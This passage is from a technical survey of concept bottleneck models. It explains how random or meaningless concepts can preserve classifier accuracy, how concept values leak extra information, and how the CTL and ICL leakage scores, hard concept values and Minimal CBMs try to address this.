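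- The concept values are *c* = σ(*Pa*), where *P* is a random matrix with at least *m* rows and σ is a function that can be reversed.

Reversing σ gives *PUz*, which is a set of at least *m* linear equations in the *m* unknowns *z*. Because *P* is random, the equations have exactly one solution with probability 1. The predictor can therefore recover *z*, rebuild *a*, and apply the original classifier:

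*h*(*c*) = softmax(*WU*(*PU*)⁺σ⁻¹(*c*)),

where (*PU*)⁺ is the matrix that solves the equations. The result equals the original prediction for every image.

Suppose, for example, that every representation (*a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃) satisfies *a*₃ = *a*₁ + *a*₂, so it has three numbers but only two dimensions. Someone labels the arbitrary sum *a*₁ + 2*a*₂ "hooked beak" and the sum *a*₁ + *a*₃ "dark wings". For the representation (3, 1, 4), the two concept values are 5 and 7. The predictor can recover the full representation by solving *a*₁ + 2*a*₂ = 5 and 2*a*₁ + *a*₂ = 7. It can then make the same predictions as the original classifier, although neither value has anything to do with beaks or wings.

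Real representations probably lie near a curved surface rather than in a flat subspace. A theorem on random projections still applies to such surfaces. The number of random concepts it requires grows in proportion to *m* but only with the logarithm of *d*, and it is larger for more strongly curved surfaces. When the surface is curved, the predictor may have to be nonlinear to recover the representation.

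Srivastava and colleagues had earlier proved a related result that does not require a low-dimensional surface. If *k* random concepts replace a representation of *d* numbers, the average squared error in reproducing a linear score with weights *w* is at most

λ(1 − *k*/*d*)‖*w*‖²,

where λ is the largest variance of the representation in any direction. The bound falls steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero at *k* = *d*. The label-free ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts on top of a representation of 2,048 numbers, so by this measure it is far beyond the point at which random concepts would lose nothing.

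Both proofs show what a predictor could do, not what any trained model does. Schmalwasser and colleagues add some evidence that the information survives. They trained a linear decoder to rebuild the representation from the random concept values, and its error fell steadily as the number of concepts grew. A model with well-chosen concepts might still use them as intended, but its accuracy would not distinguish it from a model that ignores their meaning.

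### Limiting the concepts behind each decision

A random layer needs many concepts to carry the whole representation, so one response is to allow only a few. Srivastava and colleagues compare models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of nonzero final-layer weights per class. The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5 and the average accuracy over six NEC settings from 5 to 30.

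| Concept layer | Birds, NEC 5 | Birds, average | ImageNet, NEC 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 68.9% | 73.4% | 41.5% | 62.0% |
| Label-free | 53.5% | 69.1% | 60.3% | 67.9% |
| VLG-CBM | 75.8% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.0% |

The limit works as intended on ImageNet, where the random layer falls well behind the other two, but it barely works on the birds. With five concepts per class, random weights still reach 68.9% there, 15 points above the label-free model. The frozen network in this test had already been trained to tell the 200 species apart, which may be why a few arbitrary sums are enough.

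The limit also makes short explanations more complete. Many tools list only the five concepts that contribute most to a prediction. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class, 49% of the label-free model's predictions changed, so a list of five would have omitted much of the basis for those predictions. Only 0.12% changed for VLG-CBM, which was trained with an NEC of 5.

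De Santis and colleagues object that the NEC restricts tasks with few classes too severely. With three classes, an average of five weights per class allows at most 15 concepts for the whole task, even though images within one class may look very different. Their alternative, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), is calculated for each decision. A concept's contribution to a class score is the size of its value times its weight, and the NCC is the smallest number of concepts that together make up at least 95% of the total. If five concepts contribute 5, 3, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the NCC is 3 because the first three make up 95%.

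Zhao and colleagues penalise the length of the whole list instead. They divide accuracy by (log*ₖ* *m*)^0.25, where *m* is the number of concepts and *k* is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could separate the classes. For 200 species, *k* is 8, so the accuracy of a model with 512 concepts is divided by about 1.32. This rewards compact lists, even if their concepts are meaningless.

None of these counts helps if the labels reveal the class. When De Santis and colleagues replaced VLG-CBM's bird concepts with random words, the model still came close to black-box accuracy with only one or two concepts per decision. The detector had searched for each word only in images of the classes to which the word was assigned, so a word assigned to a single species was never marked present in any other and was nearly equivalent to that species' label. Zhao and colleagues' labels also depend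 on the class, so the same objection probably applies to part of their gain, although they let several classes share a concept.

When De Santis and colleagues had the detector search for every concept in every image, VLG-CBM's accuracy on the birds fell to 69.1% at an NCC of 5, and random words did slightly worse than real concepts. Their own model clearly beat its random-word version at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two were similar from about 10 upwards. They acknowledge that random words do much better than chance even at low NCCs. The best evidence that the named concepts contribute to accuracy therefore comes from the models that use very few concepts per decision, which still trail the black box by 3 to 7 points.

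The amount of leakage also depends on the dataset. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tested several machine-labelled models for leakage. VLG-CBM largely avoided it on computer-drawn 3D shapes, where it predicted the labels poorly, but scored 92% on a leakage test with photographs of celebrities.

### Adding a nonlinear layer

Tapli and colleagues trace part of the problem to the architecture. In a label-free model, the concept layer multiplies the frozen network's representation *f*(*x*) by a matrix *W*₁, and the predictor multiplies the result by a matrix *W*₂. The class scores are *W*₂*W*₁*f*(*x*), and since *W*₂*W*₁ is a single matrix, the whole model is a linear probe on the frozen network, which they call the linearity problem.

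Tapli and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs" and with words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes stayed above 85%. The algebra alone does not guarantee such a result, because if *W*₁ has only a few rows, the product can match only some linear probes, and the choice of concepts then matters. But they used 2,500 random strings, more than the 2,048 numbers in the ResNet-50 representation, so the concept layer could preserve all the information in that representation.

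The proposed remedy is to compute the concept values with two linear layers and a ReLU between them, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The two matrices can then no longer be combined into one. With this change, accuracy was roughly 25 points lower with random strings than with relevant concepts, and the results varied much more between training runs.

The remedy lowered accuracy on the same 100 classes from 88.0% with the linear concept layer to 82.3% with the nonlinear one, while a linear probe reached 91.3%. Tapli and colleagues raised the nonlinear version's accuracy to 85.6% by distillation, which trains the label predictor to match the probe's class scores as well as the correct labels. The concept layer is already fixed at that stage, so distillation changes only how the predictor weighs the concepts. It may still make the predictor rely on unintended information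 in the concept values, and Tapli and colleagues recommend testing for this.

After a drop of 25 points from about 85%, the random strings still give around 60% accuracy, while guessing among 100 classes would give 1%. The nonlinear layer makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts, but meaningless concepts still provide most of the information needed for classification.

Tapli and colleagues also propose a check that requires no training. They score each image against all the concepts with a vision-language model, a network such as CLIP that compares images with text. They then convert the 100 highest scores into probabilities and compute their entropy. Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out, as expected when the list suits the images. With a model called SAIL, the entropy on the ImageNet classes was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings,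 close to the maximum of 4.61. With CLIP, the entropy was almost the same for relevant concepts (4.479) and Roman law (4.480). On the birds, CLIP produced lower entropy for Roman law (4.42) than for the birds' own attributes (4.46). The check therefore depends on the scoring model, and it fails with CLIP, which many of these bottlenecks use.

### Testing the concept layer directly

Schmalwasser and colleagues took a more direct approach and compared the concept values with true concept labels. They used Elements, a set of computer-drawn objects that vary in shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. Besides concept accuracy, they measured task accuracy in two ways, first with the usual predictor trained on the model's own concept values, and then with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concept values are right. Unlike a trained predictor, the fixed rule can't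 learn to compensate for wrong concept values.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, trained predictor | Task accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all show the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, several objects of which at least one shows it | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
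| True labels with 25% random errors, task images | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP, task images | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, task images | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, task images | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained predictor was almost perfect in every row, so none of these failures would have shown up in task accuracy. With Grounding DINO's labels, the fixed rule did little better than guessing among the 36 classes, which would give about 3%.

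Concept accuracy can also mislead. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any image. Grounding DINO often failed to detect the ones that were present, which lowers concept accuracy only slightly but leaves the fixed rule with almost no information. In the second row, 30% of the concept answers were wrong but the rule still worked, possibly because the concept scores were in the right order while the threshold between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place.

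Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two sources of wrong concepts. One is a difference between the images that teach the concept and the images of the task. Averaged over all concepts, the layer trained on very different images, such as abstract patterns, was right 98% of the time on images of that kind but only 77% of the time on the drawn objects. They use a known bound from the theory of learning across datasets:

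task error ≤ error on the auxiliary images + ½*D* + sampling term + λ.

*D* measures how much the frozen network's representations of the two sets of images differ, and λ is the combined error of the best single concept classifier on both sets. They treat λ as negligible because the concept means the same thing in both. But λ is negligible only if one linear rule can also recognise the concept in both sets, which the frozen network may not allow.

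To estimate *D*, they train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and compute 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is its error rate. If the classifier does no better than chance, ε is 0.5 and *D* is 0. If it is wrong 5% of the time, *D* is 1.8 and the bound adds 0.9 to an error that cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. The estimate is more useful for ranking auxiliary datasets. Across pairs of datasets, its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 in a test that paired the bird photographs with Broden. The estimate requires no concept labels for the task's images.

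The other source is systematic error in machine-made labels. Suppose a labeller marks "boat" in every image that contains water. The concept layer can reproduce these labels best by responding to water, so it learns water under the name "boat". More training images with the same kind of label would not help. For a linear concept layer with a standard loss, Schmalwasser and colleagues show that training on the machine labels leads to the same solution as training on the true ones if

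E[(machine label − true label) × *f*ⱼ(*x*)] = 0

for every dimension *j* of the representation. Perfect labels satisfy this, but so do wrong ones whose errors are unrelated to anything the network detects, because such errors cancel out on average.

Random flips do less harm for a similar reason. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, 75% of the striped objects and 25% of the plain ones are labelled "striped". The concept layer becomes less confident, but a threshold of 0.5 still separates the two groups, which is consistent with the 98% concept accuracy in the table. However, random flips in the bird labels sharply reduced task accuracy in Park and colleagues' experiments, so random errors aren't harmless in general. One possible reason is that a linear layer on a frozen network has less capacity to memorise individual wrong labels than a network trained end to end.

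The errors of all three machine labellers correlated with the frozen network's representation, both on Elements and on the birds. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest using the strength of this correlation to choose between labellers. On Elements, the correlation was lowest for Grounding DINO, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. But these values are close, and Grounding DINO's labels produced the concept layer that did worst with the fixed rule. The correlation does not measure how large the errors are or which concepts they affect, so it cannot replace a check against at least some true labels.

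## What do concept values carry besides the concept?

A concept layer can predict every concept correctly and still pass the label predictor information beyond those concepts. For the four equally common species that differ only in wing colour and beak shape, suppose the encoder's value for "dark wings" is 0.95 for dark-winged birds with a hooked beak and 0.85 for those with a straight one. For light-winged birds, it is 0.15 with a hooked beak and 0.05 with a straight one. A threshold of 0.5 gives a concept accuracy of 100%, but the four values also identify the species. Someone given the explanation "dark wings, therefore species A" would not know that beak shape had contributed.

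This extra information is leakage, and it comes in two kinds. Espinosa Zarlenga defines the first, which concerns the label, as

I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y),

where Cᵢ is the true concept, Ĉᵢ the model's value for it and Y the label. In the example, the true concept carries one bit about the species and the model's value carries two. The second kind, interconcept leakage, occurs when the value for one concept carries more information about another concept than the true labels would. Knowing a bird's true wing colour says nothing about its beak, but the value for "dark wings" reveals the beak completely. The two kinds coincide here because the beak helps to determine the species.

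### Why a probability reveals more than yes or no

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage, which earlier work had blamed on joint training, also occurs when the encoder is trained without the task labels. In one experiment, a sequential model had to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contained no fours or fives, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". Odd and even digits were equally common, so a predictor using the true concepts would be right only half the time. The predictor was right 69% of the time when it used the encoder's probabilities instead.

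A concept's probability depends on how far the input's representation lies from the concept's decision boundary. If *h* is the representation just before the concept layer, the concept's logit is *w*·*h* + *b*, and dividing it by the length of *w* gives the signed distance from the boundary to *h*. The sigmoid function always increases, so each probability corresponds to exactly one distance. Suppose the logit for "is a 4" is *h*₁ − 5. An image with *h*₁ = 1 gets a probability of about 0.02, and an image with *h*₁ = 3 gets about 0.12. Both are clear cases of "no", but if odd digits tend to lie near 1 and even digits near 3, a threshold of 0.05 separates most odd digits from most even ones. A second concept whose boundary runs in another direction gives a second coordinate of *h*.

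Mahinpei and colleagues found this pattern in their experiment with images of digits. The values for "is a 4" correlated at −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and those for "is a 5" at −0.67. Position along that direction was enough to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

They repeated the test on artificial points with two features and three mutually exclusive concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy, the encoder's outputs with 95.9% and the original features with 99.3%. The encoder had mostly passed on the features, slightly distorted. Adding a sigmoid to its outputs lowered accuracy to 89.5%. A sigmoid is reversible, so in principle it destroys no information, but it squeezes large differences between logits into small differences between probabilities, which are harder for a predictor to use.

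This matters for anyone who treats a concept model as evidence about the world. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even if a value called "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, tremors and the disease may not be strongly related in the data.

### When a concept is missing from the list

In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues tested an incomplete concept set. They drew three independent numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and computed seven input features from them. The three concepts were whether *x*, *y* and *z* were each positive, and the label was "yes" if at least two of the numbers were. They then trained a joint bottleneck on the concepts for *x* and *y* only.

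The true values of those two concepts determine the label when they agree, which is half the time; otherwise, the label depends entirely on *z*. The best possible accuracy from these concepts alone is therefore 75%. Mahinpei and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, with ties counting as half. Half of the "yes" examples and half of the "no" examples fall in the cases where the concepts disagree, so a quarter of all yes–no pairs are ties and the best possible AUC is 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875. A network trained on the two true concepts reached 0.875. The bottleneck model, which also had only two concept values, reached 0.999.

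The values of the two named concepts contained the missing information. Each value predicted whether *z* was positive with an AUC of about 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5. Even when all three concepts had labels, each value predicted the other two concepts with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67, although the concepts were independent.

One remedy is to add an unlabelled dimension that can represent whatever the list omits. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this and concluded that the new dimension did not consistently represent *z*, because its AUC for *z* averaged 0.4 with a spread of 0.4. That average is hard to interpret because an unlabelled dimension has no fixed sign. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, so the dimension may have represented *z* well in many runs. The extra dimension did reduce the leakage, but the two named values still predicted *z* with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, which is stronger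 evidence that the remedy is incomplete.

### Whitened concepts can still predict each other

Concept whitening removes the correlations between dimensions, but it did not prevent interconcept leakage in a test by Mahinpei and colleagues. They used a network trained to classify digits from 1 to 6 by whether they were less than 4. They aligned one dimension with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", but none with "is a 3". A small network could then predict any of the three concepts from any single dimension with over 95% accuracy.

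A whitened concept can still carry other information for two reasons. First, zero correlation rules out only a linear relationship. If *a* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then *a* and *a*² have a correlation of 0, yet *a* determines *a*². Second, in image networks, one "dimension" is a grid of activations covering different parts of the image. The usual checks of a whitened concept reduce this grid to a single number, but later layers can use all of it.

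The final weights were also misleading. "Is a 1" and "is a 2" matter equally for the task, but their dimensions had weights of 0.874 and 0.056. This run was better than most, in which only one of the two dimensions learned to recognise its concept well.

### Do yes-or-no values solve the problem?

Thresholding a concept to a hard value removes its distance from the boundary. Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether this is enough to stop concepts from carrying extra information, using concepts that had no meaning. They took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and split the space of pixel values with random planes. Each concept was which side of one plane an image fell on. The table shows how accurately these concepts predicted whether the digit was odd or even, averaged over ten runs.

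| Random concepts | Hard values | Soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Soft values always gave higher accuracy than hard values, by a margin that grew from 3 to 14 percentage points. But ten meaningless yes-or-no answers were enough for 73% accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concept values take. Under the formal definition, however, only the gap between the two columns is leakage. The hard values are the true labels of the random concepts, so they contain no information beyond those concepts. Their accuracy shows that a concept can be useful without being meaningful, which is a separate problem from leakage.

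The bird dataset has a similar difficulty. Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint bottleneck and then fitted a new linear classifier to its concept values. With majority-vote labels, the classifier named the species correctly for 69.0% of the photographs using soft values and 68.5% using hard (thresholded) values. Thresholding barely changed accuracy because the majority-vote labels themselves identify the species. With labels for individual photographs, thresholding lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 52.1%.

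A hard value can leak information in the formal sense only through its errors. If an encoder wrongly predicts "dark wings" mainly for one light-winged species, those errors help to identify the species. Like most other methods of removing leakage, hard values tend to lower task accuracy.

Mahinpei and colleagues suggested using the gap between soft and hard values as a sign that the concept list needs work. In their example, half of all apples and half of all grapefruit sell, so the type of fruit doesn't help predict sales, but customers want small apples and acidic grapefruit. Soft values would predict sales better than hard ones, which might prompt an expert to split apples by size and grapefruit by acidity.

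### Measuring leakage in bits

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the two definitions into scores. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of concept *i* is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y)),

where ĉᵢ is the model's value, cᵢ the true concept and H(y) the total uncertainty about the label. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) of concepts *i* and *j* is

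ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Both scores range from 0 to 1, and a model's overall scores are averages over its concepts. In the example with four species, H(y) is two bits, so the CTL of "dark wings" is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. If the value for "hooked beak" is a plain yes or no, the ICL of the pair is 1/√(2 × 1) − 0, or about 0.71.

These quantities are not known exactly in practice, so Parisini and colleagues estimate them with a nearest-neighbour method. For each example, the method finds the distance to the third-nearest example, measured on both variables together, then counts how many examples lie within that distance on each variable alone. When many examples are close on one variable but not on the other, this indicates that the variables are nearly independent. The method becomes biased when a concept's representation is a long list of numbers, so Parisini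 and colleagues do not apply these two formulas to such representations.

When the two scores are used to compare models, one model counts as leakier than another only if both its scores are clearly higher, or if one is higher and the other is about the same. If one score is higher and the other lower, the rule doesn't rank the models.

### How well the scores predict interventions

Interventions can test for information hidden in a concept value. If the predictor relies on that information, replacing the value with the true one deletes it and may make the prediction worse. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may store information about the spread in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would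 then also change what the predictor receives about the spread.

Their intervention score measures this damage. It is the accuracy of a predictor trained on the true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own predictor when given the true concepts. In one comparison on images of simple 3D shapes, two models both had 100% concept accuracy and 100% task accuracy. The model with a concept-loss weight of 0.1 had an intervention score of 0, while the model with a weight of 0.01 had a score of 0.674. CTL and ICL also distinguished the two models.

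Parisini and colleagues then trained at least 60 models on each of eight datasets and correlated the leakage scores with the intervention score. For CTL the correlation ranged from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on 3D shapes, with 0.72 on the birds. CTL therefore accounts for about half of the variation in intervention score between models on the birds and about a quarter on skin lesions. For ICL the correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.86.

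They compared CTL and ICL with an older measure, the oracle impurity score, which is computed by training a small network for every pair of concepts to predict one from the other's value. CTL had a higher correlation than the older score on all eight datasets and ICL on only five, although they report that both outperform it on every dataset. CTL and ICL have a clearer advantage on independently trained models with hard values, where little or no leakage should occur. Both were close to zero for these models, while the older score was not.

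The intervention score is an imperfect standard. Parisini and colleagues argue that poor performance under intervention always indicates leakage, but that good performance does not rule it out. The first claim is too strong for models that pass logits to the predictor, because a badly chosen replacement value can also cause errors.

### What makes a model leak

Parisini and colleagues used the scores to test four causes of leakage. The first is a low weight λ on the concept loss. Raising λ reduced leakage, but never to zero. Above a λ of about 10, leakage sometimes rose again or the model failed to learn the task. On one artificial dataset, only three in five training runs with λ that high reached 90% task accuracy.

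Another cause is that the representation can hold more information than the concept needs. A yes-or-no concept needs one bit, but a probability or logit can hold far more. Models that used logits had a higher minimum than models that used probabilities, and raising λ helped the logit models less.

Incomplete concept sets also increase leakage, as the missing *z* did. Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets, for example keeping 22 of the 112 bird concepts, and trained models at three values of λ. Leakage was higher than with the full set in 14 of the 15 cases. When concepts were missing, task accuracy fell at high λ but hardly changed at low λ, because leaked information made up for the missing concepts.

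The last cause of leakage is a label predictor that is too simple. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two true values can express this rule, so training may distort the concept values until a weighted sum works. When Parisini and colleagues made the labels depend on the concepts in more complex ways but kept a linear predictor, leakage increased in seven of nine cases. Researchers choose linear predictors so that people can read the weights, but this choice can make the concept values less trustworthy.

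### Training on shuffled concepts

CTL and ICL require true concept labels, which machine-labelled models usually lack. Park used a test that doesn't need them, shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining each model from scratch. A picture of a boat might receive the labels of a picture of a fox. Shuffling preserves the labels' frequencies and their relations to each other, but removes their relation to the images and the classes. A model that can predict the class only through the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance.

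On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of an ordinary bottleneck with hard values fell from 62.0% to 1.0%, which is chance. Park's model, which also uses hard values, fell to 1.0% too. A model that represents dependencies between concepts with a Gaussian distribution reached 5.0%. The label-free bottleneck reached 65.3%, slightly above its 64.8% with the correct labels.

This is probably because training on shuffled targets makes the label-free model's concept layer arbitrary, and Srivastava and colleagues' theorem on random layers suggests that 892 arbitrary concepts can still preserve most of the frozen network's representation. The model also rescales each concept's values to a standard spread, which magnifies tiny differences between images.

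To run the test, Park had to switch off the label-free method's filter for poorly matched concepts, which would have discarded every concept once the scores were shuffled. The result shows that a normally trained label-free model's accuracy is no evidence that its concepts are meaningful, but those concepts have passed the filter and may still be meaningful.

In a second test, Park took models trained on the correct labels and replaced their concept values with the reference ones. Replacing all the values raised the hard bottleneck's accuracy from 62.0% to 75.1%. The label-free model's accuracy declined from 64.8% to 61.2% as Park replaced the values of 50 concepts, and fell sharply once all had been replaced. This suggests that its predictor relied on details of the original values. But the reference labels came from CLIP, and each replacement was an average over many training images. These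 averages may form combinations that the predictor never saw in training, which could account for part of the drop.

### Does a low leakage score mean a faithful explanation?

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists CTL and ICL as faithfulness metrics. Both are relevant, but neither a high nor a low score is enough to determine whether a model's explanations are faithful.

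A high CTL means that a concept value contains information about the label that the recorded concept does not. The predictor may not use this information, since mutual information measures what any predictor could extract, however complex. The extra information may also be part of the concept itself. If annotators record only "hooked" or "not hooked", a value that reflects how strongly the beak curves will appear to leak. Annotation errors have a similar effect, because they lower I(cᵢ;y), the baseline that the score subtracts. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found noisy annotations in six of the ten datasets that concept bottleneck papers use most, so they generate artificial data in which the concepts and the rule for the label are known. Even real leakage may be acceptable, and Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some is useful when concepts are missing.

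A model can have a low CTL score despite leakage. CTL measures a net change, so a concept value scores 0 if it loses 0.2 bits about the label through concept errors and gains 0.2 bits from the background. The model's score is also an average over 112 concepts, so if one concept had a CTL of 1 and the rest had 0, the model would score only 0.009. Checking each concept's score would reveal the one bad concept, but not leakage that is offset by concept errors.

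Information can also be spread over several values. Suppose that a task has two equally common labels. One concept value secretly records whether the image is brighter than average, which is unrelated to the label. Another records "same" if brightness and label are both high or both low, and "different" otherwise. Neither value alone says anything about the label or about the other value, so CTL and ICL are both 0, yet together they determine the label. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* uses a score that covers some cases of this sort. It trains linear classifiers on growing groups of concepts, starting with those least correlated with the label, and averages how far the learned values outperform the true ones. A linear classifier would still miss the brightness code. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage for the whole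 concept layer at once, as

I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c),

which is the information that all the model's values together add once all the true concepts are known. This would detect both the brightness code and the leak that concept errors cancel out. The difficulty is that someone has to estimate two conditional entropies over many variables.

CTL and ICL scores also depend on which values are measured. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector but show the user only a probability. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger concept training lowered the CTL and ICL of these probabilities, while the vectors, which the label predictor uses, came to contain more information about other concepts. Someone who checked only the probabilities would have concluded that leakage was falling. Concept embedding models can also respond well to interventions despite severe leakage.

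Finally, a concept value can match its label perfectly and still represent something else. For example, an encoder might predict "black wings" because it recognises a crow. If it did this for every species, the values would equal the labels and both leakage scores would be 0, even though the encoder never used the wings in the image. Detecting this requires evidence about which part of the image the value depends on. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports CTL alongside tests of where in the image a concept's evidence lies and whether each true concept matches only one predicted concept. Across the human-labelled models tested, soft values leaked more than hard ones, but a model could have high concept accuracy while using evidence from the wrong part of the image.

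## What does it cost to strip out the extra information?

If the named concepts leave out something the task needs, the label predictor can get it only through leakage, so removing the leakage should lower accuracy. But the reported effects vary widely. One method lowers accuracy from 99.9% to 24.9% on one dataset, another raises the accuracy of most models that use it, and a third stays within a point of a black-box model on news articles. Comparing the concept lists, the baselines and the remaining leakage makes these results easier to reconcile.

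### Hard concepts and the dependence between them

A threshold prevents one form of leakage by hiding small differences in probability from the label predictor. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez examined why models with hard values were less accurate than models with soft ones.

Their hard models use independent training, which keeps the label predictor from learning to use extra information in the encoder's probabilities. To classify an image, the model draws 200 sets of zeros and ones according to those probabilities, predicts the label from each set and averages the predictions.

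An ordinary encoder predicts each concept separately, which causes trouble for a hard predictor because it sees only yes-or-no values drawn from the encoder's probabilities. Suppose the encoder cannot tell whether a blurred animal has fur or scales and gives each a probability of 0.5. A quarter of the draws will then have both, and another quarter will have neither. The hard predictor has to classify these draws even though the animal has exactly one of the two, whereas a soft predictor sees the probabilities and can learn what two values of 0.5 usually mean.

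Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive model predicts the concepts one at a time, each from the image and the concepts already drawn. Once it has drawn "fur", it can give "scales" a probability near 0. When someone corrects a concept, the model holds that value fixed, draws the others in order, and weights each draw by the probability it would have given the corrected value. A correction can therefore change concepts that come earlier in the order.

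The table shows the results on the bird photographs. The last column counts a photograph only if the model predicted all 112 concepts correctly.

| Model | Species accuracy | All concepts right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, sequential | 73.9% | 46.1% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7% | 47.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.7% | 81.4% |

The autoregressive model came within one point of the best soft model. Corrections improved the hard models but quickly made the soft sequential and joint models worse.

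The comparison favoured the hard models. Their label predictor had a hidden layer of 200 units, while the soft models' predictor was linear. The hard models also trained for 150 to 200 passes through the data, compared with 60 for the soft models. The majority-vote labels helped too, because a model could learn how concepts depend on each other by learning what each species looks like. This would explain why the autoregressive model's two accuracies are almost equal.

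Havasi and colleagues also predicted a warning score for hospital patients from 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", derived from the patients' vital signs. The autoregressive model reached 48.5%, compared with 46.6% for the plain hard model and 48.0% for the best soft one. It took about seven times as long as a soft model to make each pass through the data.

Later comparisons gave all models the same encoder. With ResNet-18 on the birds, Park reports accuracies of 67.3% for the plain hard model, 69.2% for the autoregressive one and 69.9% for a stochastic CBM, which draws all the concept logits together from a correlated Gaussian distribution. To use a correction, the stochastic model must convert it into a single logit and adjust the other logits to match. Park found that this adjustment can move the other logits in the wrong direction. On two datasets of everyday photographs, the model's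 accuracy dropped after the first few corrections.

Park's own model instead learns typical combinations of concepts, called latent classes, and estimates how likely each one is for a given image. Suppose two classes are equally likely, and "black crown" and "black throat" each have a probability of 0.9 in the first class and 0.1 in the second. If someone confirms the black crown, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first class from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of a black throat then rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This update is exact and needs no sampling, which helps explain why a few corrections improved this model so much.

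### Minimal CBMs

Hard values limit what the label predictor receives, but the representation from which the model computes them may still contain anything. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to remove the extra information from the representation itself. They point out that the usual concept loss requires each dimension to encode its concept but does not prevent it from encoding other information. At the extreme, a dimension could encode the entire image and still predict its concept perfectly.

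Their Minimal CBM adds a penalty on

I(Z*ⱼ*; X | C*ⱼ*),

which is the information that dimension *j* gives about the input X once its true concept C*ⱼ* is known. It is zero only if every image with the same concept label produces the same distribution of values. Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a real network, so training minimises an upper bound on it:

1. The encoder outputs a number *f*ⱼ(*x*) for each concept, and the model adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.
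2. The researchers fix a target for each concept value, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent.
3. The penalty is the KL divergence between two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on *f*ⱼ(*x*) and the other on the target. It equals ½(*f*ⱼ(*x*) − target)².

The total loss is the label loss plus β times the concept losses plus γ times the squared distances from the targets. The γ term pulls each dimension towards a fixed value that depends only on the true concept.

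The encoder from the earlier example gave "dark wings" a probability of 0.95 for hooked beaks and 0.85 for straight ones. The logits are about 2.94 and 1.73, so the penalties are about 0.002 and 0.80. Training can reduce the total by moving both logits to 3, where they no longer indicate the beak's shape. Until then, the two logits are only 1.2 standard deviations apart, so the noise hides part of the difference.

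The fixed targets also give interventions a clear meaning, since a user corrects a concept to "yes" by setting its dimension to +3. Almudévar and colleagues object to the percentile rule that Koh and colleagues used for logits because it treats a concept's label as if it determined the logit. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of logits among images with a given label also depends on how common each logit is, and inverting the sigmoid does not account for this. The objection does not apply to hard models, where 0 and 1 are the natural replacements. For logit models, a developer could estimate the right distribution from training images that have the label, but each value would still reflect whatever else the dimension encodes.

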